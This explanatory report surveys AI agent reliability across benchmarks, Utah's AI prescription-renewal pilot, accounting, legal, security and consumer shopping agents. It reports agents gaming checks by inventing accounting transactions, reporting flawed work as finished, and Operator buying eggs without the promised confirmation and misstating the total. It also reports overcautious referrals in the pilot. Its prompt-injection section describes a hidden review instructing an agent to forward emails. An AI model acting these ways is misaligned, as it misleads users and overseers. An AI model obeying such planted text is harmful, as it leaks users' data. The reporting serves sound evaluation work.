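A newer test, ORGWorld, includes more of these complications. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes 56 simulated companies, each with nine workplace systems, a 29-document handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent works a nine-hour day, and new tasks can arrive before it finishes earlier ones. It passes only if it completes every duty and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than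 20%. The best result is surprisingly high for an all-or-nothing test. But a program grades each day, so the test can't assess work that calls for a client's judgement, and simulated colleagues may be more predictable than real ones.

The headline scores also don't show whether Fable 5.2 would succeed on the same 99 projects again. Measuring that would require repeated runs (pass^k), and the main obstacle is grading. Three graders spending 11 minutes each per project need about 130 hours between them to grade all 240 projects once, so ten passes would take more than half a working year. Even a perfect score on all 240 would fall short of the 300 runs without a failure needed to show 99% reliability.

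The Remote Labor Index, like METR's tests, scores a failed job as zero however much harm it would do. A video file that won't open gets the same mark as a floor plan with a wrong measurement, which the client might not discover until a builder has used it. OpenAI's figures on the research tasks its own staff delegate come from real work, but they are also success rates and don't measure the harm a failure would do.

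Test designers have also had other priorities in choosing the work. GDPval selected industries by their contribution to the US economy, and JobBench selected duties that workers want to hand over. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and finance. This is a sensible way to follow the progress of expensive models, but a firm deciding whether to let an agent work unattended also needs to know how serious the consequences of a mistake would be, which isn't necessarily related to how valuable success is.

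## Evidence from fields where errors are costly

In some fields, a single wrong action can injure a patient, misstate a company's debts or lose a court case. Agents have begun to work in several of these fields, mostly in simulations or with a person approving each action. The most direct evidence comes from medicine, because Utah has allowed an AI system to handle prescription renewals for real patients and has published some of the results.

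### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health service, has handled prescription renewals for Utah residents since January 2026. State law normally leaves these decisions to licensed clinicians. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) suspends enforcement against the company for 12 months.

A patient who needs more blood-pressure tablets proves their identity and photographs the old bottle or its label. The system looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a prescription database, and passes the case to a doctor if the dose or schedule has changed. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers meet clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or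 90 days. The patient pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

The agreement reduces human review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision after it is made. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

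Doctronic's founders describe a stricter first stage, in which a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication (Fortune, 2026). The agreement's drug list has nine categories, so doctors would have to approve 2,250 renewals in advance rather than 250.

The last stage would be slow to reveal a rare error. If the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets one wrong, a 5–10% sample would take 10 to 20 months on average to include an incorrect one.

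### The pilot's results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when doctors still had to approve everything. Of every 100 cases, the system recommended renewal in 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and asked for more information on the other six or so. A second doctor reviewed those and approved all but about two. Doctors considered about nine of the 28 referrals overcautious.

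Doctronic's public figure of 97% agreement counts a renewal as correct if either doctor approved it. Only disputed renewals went to a second doctor, so the second review could only raise the figure from the original 91%. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the approved renewals. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered.

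The company has quoted an even higher figure, 99.2% agreement with clinicians. That figure matches the result of a study in its proposal to the state. The study compared treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations. Diagnoses in the study matched 81% of the time. Neither figure measures how well the system renews prescriptions.

By the end of September, Utah patients had made 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600. Nonalgorithmic, citing records obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, reports 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, the doctors disputed more than 2% of them, which is well short of 99.9% reliability. This rate counts disputed decisions, not injuries. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*,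 a status page from about three months into the pilot, rates the reported disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst and records no serious safety incidents.

The lack of serious incidents is weak evidence that the system could work alone. Even 600 renewals without a serious incident would only show, with 95% confidence, that such incidents happen in fewer than 1 in 200 renewals. Doctors also approved every renewal in the first stage, so the clean record reflects the work of both the AI and the doctors. And a patient who keeps taking an unsuitable drug may not fall ill for months.

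Nobody has published the rate at which doctors wrongly renew prescriptions, so there is no direct human standard for judging the pilot. The closest substitute comes from *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, which report that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. That agreement is not reassuring when reviewers lack information they need, because two doctors who read the same incomplete history can both approve the same mistake.

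Missing information is the critics' main concern. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. The system can ask whether a patient has had a test, but the patient may not remember the result. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the medical board, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now." He adds that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

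Clinicians don't always review ordinary renewals carefully either. Doctronic's proposal notes that they often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the information available in the pilot with what clinicians usually have when they renew a drug, while considering whether to require access to patients' existing records. The state's slides list better access to records among the planned improvements. Even without laboratory results, a system that asked every patient about side effects and interactions could well be safer than a doctor who signs a batch of renewals between appointments. The published data can't settle this because they include no comparison group of patients whose doctors renewed their drugs in the usual way.

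The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That reason will no longer apply in the pilot's later stages. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

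The state has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and begun an independent evaluation with ten volunteer clinicians. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its referrals unnecessary. This would save doctors' time, but it could let through more renewals that both reviewers would reject. According to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), a separate Utah program lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne, though doctors must review every case.

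A patient harmed by a renewal may struggle to recover the cost. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI. But according to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers, the company's terms of service deny that a doctor–patient relationship exists, cap damages and require individual arbitration. The state also waived the usual duty to keep and provide a medical record, which a patient might need as evidence. Utah's slides mention changes to the terms to clarify liability.

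### Agents working in patient records

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested their agent, MIRA, on emergency cases in a simulated hospital record system. MIRA questioned patients, ordered blood tests and scans, made diagnoses, prescribed drugs and arranged surgery or admission. The cases came from real hospital records, and a language model played each patient from the doctors' notes.

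On 311 cases covering eight medical conditions, MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified doctors working under the same conditions. A second group, mostly doctors still in training, scored 71.1%. MIRA made a little over half as many errors as the board-certified doctors. Someone has to diagnose these patients, so MIRA's accuracy relative to doctors matters more than how far it falls short of 99.9%.

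The test setup favoured the agent, however. The doctors had to question a simulated patient by text and couldn't examine anyone. The simulated patient answered reworded questions consistently 99.4% of the time, which is probably more consistent than a frightened patient in an emergency department would be. The test also covered only eight known conditions, a small part of emergency medicine. Ferber and colleagues call for prospective studies in real care before conclusions are drawn about safety.

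MIRA's accuracy varied a lot between conditions. On the full set of 574 cases, it identified 98.6% of appendicitis cases but only 72.4% of pneumonia cases. The doctors also did worse on pneumonia. Some of these errors may come from the records, since a discharge diagnosis doesn't always capture what was known when the patient arrived.

Agents have done much worse on long tasks that require many correct actions. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for advice. The agent might have to find old test results, calculate a patient's risk of stroke, order a drug at the right dose and write a management plan. The average task takes 27 tool calls. Programs check the orders in the record system, and a language model grades much of the reasoning and writing.

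GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46% of tasks on a single try and 28% on all three tries. If it had a 46% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 10% on all three, so its successes were concentrated on certain tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 29% on a single try. Both models are from spring 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher.

Older models score far better on shorter tasks in a similar record system. MedAgentBench has 300 tasks, most of which ask for a single action such as finding a laboratory value. *Medmarks* (2026) reports a 91% success rate for GPT-4.1, or 98% when the agent could remember earlier tasks. An agent with a 98% chance of success on each of 27 independent steps would complete them all only 58% of the time, so the length of PhysicianBench's tasks could explain much of the gap. The tasks also differ in kind. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*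 (2026) notes that only three of MedAgentBench's 300 tasks require a medication order, and that its server acknowledges orders without saving them. A high score on MedAgentBench is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent prescribes.

Using a second agent to check the first can work badly in hospitals, as a trial in Northern California showed. *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* describes two agents that judged whether doctors had been right to order blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. When the researchers told the first agent what it was judging, it always sided with the doctors. When they told the second agent that the first might make mistakes, it overruled nearly all of the first agent's judgments.

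The researchers then rewrote the instructions so that they didn't tell either agent which test it was assessing. The pair now correctly classified 77% of the appropriate orders but only 36% of the inappropriate ones. Overall they were right 55% of the time, only slightly better than the roughly 54% they would have scored by calling every order inappropriate.

### Company accounts and payments

In July 2025, Penrose, an accounting software company, tested how accurately AI agents could close a real software firm's books for each month of a year. It compared their work with an accountant's version of the same books. The best models, from Anthropic and xAI, were more than 95% accurate in the first few months, but every model had fallen below 85% by the end of the year.

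Errors accumulated because each month starts with the previous month's balances. If an agent records a $3,000 loan repayment as an expense in January, the debt on the books stays $3,000 too high until someone corrects it. The cash balance still matches the bank statement, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the mistake. Some agents also got past the checks by adding unrelated or invented transactions until the totals agreed. Current models would probably make fewer of these errors, but a firm that looks only at the totals would still miss them. The company is harmed first, through tax penalties or bad decisions, and lenders who relied on the accounts may also lose money.

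Current safeguards for agents that spend money mainly limit the size of a mistake. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the customer sign a digital mandate stating what the agent may buy and at what price. In the US, securities rules already require brokers to block orders above preset limits, whether a person or a program places them. An agent can still buy the wrong thing within its limit.

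### Legal work and false citations

Lawyers have had trouble using AI to cite cases, though citations are much easier to check than a set of accounts. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim in which 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The court warned that lawyers who submit false citations could face contempt proceedings.

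These errors came from chatbots, but specialised tools make related ones. Stanford researchers tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found false or unsupported statements in a sixth to a third of the answers. The products date from 2024, so the rate has probably fallen since. The best score on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of longer assignments that includes corporate law, was still only about 50% in June 2026.

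Courts have responded to invented citations by holding the lawyer who signs a document responsible for it, whatever software drafted it. This gives lawyers a strong reason to check, though the client may still lose the case. Looking up a cited case takes a minute or two, but it won't show whether the case supports the argument. Deciding that takes a lawyer's judgement and much longer.

### Software flaws and mathematical proofs

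Some of the most consistent results come from computer security. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though nobody was defending the network. An agent gets clear feedback during an attack because each attempt either gives it access to the next machine or fails.

When a defender's agent suspects a flaw in a program, it can write an input that crashes the program, and anyone can run that input to confirm the flaw. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Confirming that a patch is safe is harder, because the patch has to remove the flaw without breaking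 anything else.

A vulnerability report that doesn't demonstrate the flaw leaves someone else to check whether it is real. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026 after receiving a large number of worthless ones, many written with AI. Fewer than one report in 20 in the previous year had described a real vulnerability, and the volunteers who maintain the program had to read the rest.

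Mathematics has an even stronger check in Lean, a programming language in which an author writes a proof in enough detail for a small program to verify each step. An agent can fail hundreds of times, but Lean accepts a proof only when every step follows. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended, because a correct proof of the wrong statement also passes.

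Ordinary written proofs lack the protection of a formal proof checker such as Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts because of a sign error. Human readers can easily overlook a missing minus sign, but Lean would have rejected the faulty step. Such errors mainly waste the time of mathematicians who read the proof or build on it.

### Autonomous weapons

When a weapon selects and attacks a target without human approval, nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current AI systems are not reliable enough and can't exercise the judgement of trained soldiers, and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. Anthropic accepted that these weapons might eventually become important for national defence, and offered to work with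 the department on making them more reliable.

The department wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but it objected to a supplier deciding which military uses to allow. When Anthropic kept its restrictions, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Since 2012, US policy has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack.

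Reliability was therefore only part of the dispute. Anthropic's statement gave no error rate, and measuring one would be difficult. A test would need realistic targets, civilians and an enemy trying to deceive the system, and the results might not carry over to another war.

### Difficulty or ease of checking

| Work | What checks the result | Measured failures | People on the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
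| Prescription renewals in Utah | Doctors, using the history the AI gathered | Both doctors disputed about 3% of recommended renewals | Doctors disagree with each other about as often as with the AI |
| Emergency diagnosis, simulated | The diagnosis at discharge | 12.2% | 21.9% for board-certified doctors |
| Long tasks in patient records | Programs and a language model, after the agent has finished | 54% | No comparable figure |
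| A year of company accounts | Bank balances, then an accountant's books | More than 15% by the end of the year | The accountant's books were the standard |
| Legal research | The lawyer, if the lawyer looks | A sixth to a third of answers | No comparable figure |
| Breaking into a test network | Whether the attack works | None in completed runs | No comparable figure |

Difficulty for people explains little of the difference in reliability between these fields. Few people can break into a well-protected network, while any legal assistant can cite a real case. Difficulty matters much more within a single field. Agents do far better on short tasks in patient records than on long ones, and MIRA diagnosed appendicitis more reliably than pneumonia.

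Ease of checking fits the differences between fields better, but false citations are an exception. They are among the easiest errors to detect, yet they reached judges because nobody checked them. A monthly check of the accounts tested the totals, but many of the errors were in the categories. So a check helps only if it runs before the work takes effect and covers the mistakes the agent is likely to make.

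Agents also benefit from seeing results while they are still working. After a failed attack or a rejected proof, an agent knows to try something else. In PhysicianBench, however, the record system confirms a new drug order whether or not the dose is right, and the programs that check the dose run only at the end. Rahman and colleagues found the same contrast, with agents often recovering from mistakes in software engineering but rarely in computer use.

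A good check also changes which success rate matters. A mathematician can discard 99 failed proofs and keep the one that Lean accepts, so only one attempt has to succeed (pass@k). A pharmacy renewing prescriptions for 100 different patients can't do this, because every renewal has to be right.

These comparisons can't fully separate the two explanations. Developers also train models most heavily on work that a program can score, so agents may have had more practice at code and mathematics. The tests span more than two years of rapid progress, which makes the accounting and legal research results look worse next to the security result than they would if the same models had done all three.

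A better test would give one agent the same patient-record tasks twice, once with the ordinary system and once with a system that rejects unsafe doses and asks for another order. If the agent did much better with the second system, that would suggest it mainly lacked feedback. Liu and colleagues' results suggest the improvement would be smaller, because the agents also failed to find the right information and reason correctly about it, and a dose check would not catch a safe dose of a drug ordered for the wrong disease.

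## Consumer agents compared with their demonstrations

In the first stage of Utah's pilot, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. A person who asks a consumer agent to buy a laptop or book a train has no such reviewer, and may know the agent only from its maker's demonstration. A demonstration shows that an agent can do an errand, but it takes independent tests to measure how often it succeeds. For some errands, including shopping, agents still do much worse in these tests than the demonstrations suggest.

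### The products and their launches

OpenAI released its first consumer agent, Operator, in January 2025. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* says it operated a web browser by reading screenshots of the page and using a virtual mouse and keyboard. OpenAI showed it booking a restaurant and ordering groceries on partner companies' sites, including OpenTable and Instacart. OpenAI released a successor, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* reports that the launch examples included planning a breakfast menu and shopping for it.

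By December 2026, people could choose among dozens of agents. Three of the best known come from OpenAI and Meta:

- **ChatGPT Work** (OpenAI, July 2026) edits files, uses connected apps such as Gmail and Slack, browses websites and runs tasks on a schedule. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), a marketing manager at the software company Zapier credits it with finding "seven figures in potential sales", and OpenAI says its own finance team cut its month-end close from days to hours.
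- **Dots** (OpenAI, September 2026) are agents that keep working between conversations, each on its own cloud computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) limit them at launch to some of the more expensive plans, and exclude Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. In OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), the company presents them as agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities".
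- **Muse** (Meta) is free. Meta plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). This gives Meta a reason to make buying through the agent as easy as possible.

Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, compares dots to Muse, Grok Bots and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves.

Even a product's availability may differ from its launch announcement. OpenAI said the desktop version of ChatGPT Work would be available on every plan, including the free one. Seven weeks later, Willison (2026) reported in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* that only people paying at least $20 a month could use it.

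### How a demonstration overstates

Suppose an agent succeeds in ordering groceries 30% of the time, and its maker films ten independent attempts. The chance of at least one clean take is

1 − 0.7^10 = 97%.

An agent's pass@10 is the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time has about a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts. Its maker can therefore record a successful demonstration without faking anything, by filming until a take works.

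A viewer learns less from a demonstration video when the maker could choose from more attempts. An agent with a 99% success rate is 3.3 times as likely as one with a 30% rate to produce a clean run on its first attempt, but only 1.03 times as likely to produce at least one in ten attempts. A video of the best of ten attempts therefore hardly helps a viewer tell the two agents apart. A customer's success story has the same weakness when nobody says how many other customers tried the agent.

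Choosing the task has a similar effect. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday errands on live websites. The weakest model completed only five of them (3.3%), but a developer could still use those five to make impressive, genuine demonstration videos.

An agent's maker can also prepare for a demonstration by trying several wordings of the request, logging in beforehand, and picking a website that the agent handles well and that doesn't try to block bots. The request in a demonstration usually contains all the information the agent needs, whereas a real customer buying a television may forget to mention that it has to work with a games console.

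Company announcements sometimes give the number of successes without the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. For example, Visa (2025) reported in December 2025 that agents had completed hundreds of transactions with its partners, and predicted that 2025 would be the last year consumers shopped and checked out alone. By September 2026, Visa's chief product officer, Forestell (2026), conceded that agent shopping had "not caught up with the potential".

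### Operator's $31 eggs

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, spent a week with Operator in the best-known independent test of a consumer agent. The NZ Herald reprinted his article. Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, and logged in to grocery services that had his credit cards on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Operator then moved on to Instacart, and Fowler left his computer.

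A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and the tip, delivery and other fees brought the total to $31.43. Operator then reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen hid some of the fees.

OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that it was already making the confirmation rules stricter. OpenAI's safety report at launch had shown that Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases where it should have. If each purchase carried an independent 8% chance of a missed confirmation, a user who made ten purchases would have a 57% chance of at least one going through without being asked to confirm it. Instacart was one of OpenAI's launch partners,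 so the website wasn't to blame.

Fowler's other results that week were mixed. Operator booked a restaurant and changed a Facebook privacy setting, but it got a calendar date wrong and failed to negotiate with a customer service agent. When he asked for a cheaper internet plan, it offered one for $13 a month. It had missed a minus sign, and the plan cost $13 less than the $68 he was paying. When Fowler asked for the full price, Operator gave the right total and reported that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. Yash Kumar, who worked on new products at OpenAI, told AARP around that time that Operator could do a lot but "also fails miserably at a lot of things".

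The egg purchase became a standard example of agent failure. AI Incident Database lists it as *Incident 1028*, and Rabanser and colleagues cite it as a case of an agent that seemed capable in internal tests but failed in use. News coverage is also selective, however, because an unwanted purchase makes a better story than a correct restaurant booking. Neither a single reported failure nor a single successful demonstration video can show how often agents fail.

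### Hands-on tests in 2026

Reviewers have been much more impressed by the agents of 2026. In 2025, tasks in the agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas web browser tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work can work on a project for hours.

Casey Newton of Platformer tried dots in September. According to Newsroom America, his dot turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped complete an insurance form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. *How I'm Using AI Agents* (Caplan, 2026) describes testing 12 agents in October. In one week, they booked train tickets and found an important contract that Caplan had overlooked.

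These errands are better evidence than a launch video, because the reviewers brought their own files and problems. But the reviewers didn't report success rates. Newton's testing was limited, and Caplan was writing about early favourites. Several errands also ended in a draft or form that a person could read before sending.

Visa's shopping test from November 2026 has success rates. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes how 22 agents tried to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Another AI agent played the customer. It had a list of needs, such as a 30-day return period and a particular picture format, but volunteered only some of them. To succeed, the shopping agent had to ask the right questions within a reasonable time and then buy a product that met every need.

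The agents succeeded about 57% of the time overall. The best two, built on models from Google and Meta, reached 82%. A Claude agent reached 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. Some failures were wrong purchases, while in others the agent never suggested anything suitable.

Roberts reports 15 trips per agent, but no number of successes out of 15 gives 82%, 76% or 64%. All three percentages are possible with 45 trips, so Visa probably ran 15 for each product. With that many trips, the 95% margin of error on the top score is about 11 percentage points, and the first and third agents could easily swap places if the test were repeated. Visa also hosts the agents on its own website and compares them by running cost, so they may behave differently from the apps that Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI offer the public.

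The result is more believable because it is awkward for Visa. In September, Forestell argued that AI could already find products "quite well" and that the remaining challenge was to make agent shopping secure and reliable. Two months later, Visa's agents were failing at choosing the product, before payment security became an issue.

### Scores on computer-use benchmarks

Computer-use benchmarks test whether an agent can operate software through its screen. One of the most widely used, OSWorld, has 369 tasks across nine applications. When OpenAI launched Operator, it reported that the underlying model completed 38% of them, while people completed about 72%. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a different version, so its result isn't directly comparable with the Operator model's.

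Agents now score almost full marks on some office work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports a December test with 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and acted only through clicks and keystrokes, and a program checked the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks that required following a drawn line.

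Several models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading values on the screen caused 48% to 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined. Operator made this kind of error when it missed a minus sign, and the same mistake would matter just as much in a spreadsheet.

Agents seldom noticed these errors. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Rerunning the task often doesn't help, because for four of the models, 29–54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong every time.

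Artificial Analysis also gave the models the same files and let them write code instead of using a browser. The top models scored two or three points higher this way, at a half to a third of the cost. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. Where an agent can work on a file directly, doing so is probably cheaper and more dependable than using a browser, though a cursor moving by itself makes a striking demonstration.

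GPT-6 Astra scored only 62.5% on ShellBench, which, unlike this test, gives no partial credit. Rubio-Licht explains in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (2026) that ShellBench also uses short requests and messy workspaces. In such a workspace, an agent that handles Excel perfectly can still use the wrong spreadsheet.

ClawBench tests agents on 153 errands, including purchases, reservations and job applications, across 144 live websites. A browser extension blocks the final request, so no order or application goes through. Zhang and colleagues had a person complete each errand first, which shows that it was possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most, at 33.3%, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Every model failed on the same 68 errands. Sonnet 4.6 completed 44% of the daily-life errands and 23% of the travel errands.

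Many runs failed because a site's bot defences blocked the agent, which kept trying. Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 120 actions in its failed runs and 64 in its successful ones. Six of the eight models also often reached the last step but didn't press the button to submit or order. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because the errand isn't done. But if the customer is at the computer, an agent that fills in every field correctly and stops before "Place order" leaves them only the final click, and Operator should have stopped at the same point with the eggs.

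The 33.3% may therefore understate what these agents can do for someone who is watching. It may also overstate what they can do alone, because Zhang and colleagues left out errands that require an identity check or a code sent to a phone. The test dates from spring 2026, two of its eight models came out in 2025, and all eight ran in the OpenClaw scaffold. Current products would probably do considerably better, but the 98% on office files doesn't show how much better, because Excel doesn't block agents.

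### Prompt injection

Consumer agents also face deliberate attacks. A language model receives the user's request and the content of web pages in the same input, so it can mistake text on a page for an instruction. In an attack called prompt injection, someone exploits this by planting instructions where an agent will read them. For example, when an agent is comparing hotels, one review might contain hidden text with instructions to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger. The user wouldn't see the text, but the agent might follow it.

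Tests on ordinary pages can't measure this risk, because an attacker can keep trying different wordings and then reuse the one that works. If an attack succeeds on 1% of visits and 10,000 agents visit the page, it will have about 100 victims. The harm is greater when the agent can read email and send messages, because it could then leak years of correspondence, whereas an agent that can only browse has little to leak.

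The success rates that makers published for prompt injection attacks fell quickly in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that attacks on its Chrome browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November, it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a different test, in which the attacker adapted its attempts. Anthropic said this was still a meaningful risk. OpenAI wrote in December that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never be fully solved. These figures are a year old and come from the companies' own tests, so they are only a rough guide to current products.

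Some ShellBench workspaces contain planted malicious instructions, according to *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026). But the benchmark's overall safety figure combines these workspaces with many other criteria, so it doesn't show how often the attacks worked.

### Confirmations, supervision and terms

Makers limit what an agent can do on its own. Operator was supposed to ask before buying anything or sending an email. On highly sensitive sites such as banks, it stopped working unless the user watched the browser. It was also supposed to refuse certain tasks, including job applications.

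OpenAI's newer products let the user set more of the limits. ChatGPT Work users decide what it can access and when it needs their approval, and dot owners define what the dot can do on its own. OpenAI has also added Auto-review, which uses its most advanced models to check important actions in connected apps before they take effect. Like any checker built on models similar to the agent's, it may miss some of the same problems the agent does.

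Passwords are also better protected. Operator paused so that the user could type them in. Since August 2026, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser has been able to use sites that require a login without revealing the password to the model (Voorhees, 2026, *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*). This keeps attackers from stealing the password through injected instructions, but the agent could still misuse the account once it is logged in.

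Asking a user to confirm a purchase is less useful if the request contains wrong information. Even if Operator had asked Fowler to approve the eggs, it might have quoted $19.68, the wrong total it later reported. A safer design would show the price from the shop's checkout page and use ordinary software, not the model, to block the payment until the user agrees.

Confirmations also reduce the benefit of having an agent. Fowler considered Operator's constant pauses one of its biggest limitations. The problem is worse for a dot, which is meant to keep working while its owner is away. If it waits for approval, the work stops, and if it proceeds without approval, a mistake may go unnoticed until the next day.

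When an agent buys the wrong thing, the customer may have to bear the loss. Roberts notes that liability for an agent's rogue purchases is still unclear. OpenAI's US terms of use in 2025 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months. Card fraud protection may not help, since the customer gave the agent access to the card. For most household shopping, the practical remedy is the shop's return policy.

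### The case for early release

OpenAI says the browser features in ChatGPT Work build on what it learned from Atlas users. The general argument for learning from customers is that they bring websites and requests no test designer would think of, and that confirmation prompts keep the harm small while the maker learns from failures. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's head of growth, similarly expects shoppers and merchants to resolve the open questions about agents over time, as they did with online shopping.

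The argument has some support. OpenAI tightened its confirmation rules after the egg purchase, which revealed the weakness at a cost of only $31. But the models have also become much better since 2025, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from early release. Makers can also learn only from failures that someone notices. Fowler noticed the egg purchase because his card app alerted him. If customers' agents report faulty work as finished as often as agents did in the Artificial Analysis test, makers will never learn of many errors.

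### Which errands have caught up

| Errand | What companies presented | What tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Editing office files | A month-end close cut from days to hours (July 2026) | 98% of the available points for the best models (December 2026) |
| Choosing and buying a product | Hundreds of completed purchases (December 2025) | 57% success on average and 82% at best (November 2026) |
| Ordering, booking and applying on live websites | Groceries and restaurant tables (January 2025) | 33.3% success at best (spring 2026) |

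The gap has narrowed most for work on documents and files when the instructions are clear. Agents have probably improved about as much at drafting emails and filling in forms, though the evidence is mostly reviewers' experience. In these cases, the user can read the result before it takes effect.

Agents have improved less at shopping, at least when the customer's needs aren't obvious. By the break-even formula, an agent that succeeds 82% of the time is worth using without confirmation only if the loss from a wrong purchase is less than about 4.6 times the gain from a right one. At 57%, the limit is about 1.3 times. Someone who saves an hour when the agent buys the right laptop and loses two hours returning the wrong one would save time overall with the best agents but lose time with an average one. If the laptop can't be returned, even the best agent should ask for confirmation before buying.

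Agents' reliability is hardest to judge for bookings and applications, because ClawBench's results are several model generations old. An agent can safely search for flights or fill in most of an application, since a wrong suggestion does little harm. For a non-refundable ticket, the traveller should still check the date, name and final price on the airline's own page before paying.

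## Records and surveys of agents in daily use

Benchmarks measure agents on tasks that researchers chose. Companies also keep records of the real work people give agents, including vague requests and jobs that change halfway through. The most detailed published records come from AI developers, whose researchers now delegate a large share of their work to agents.

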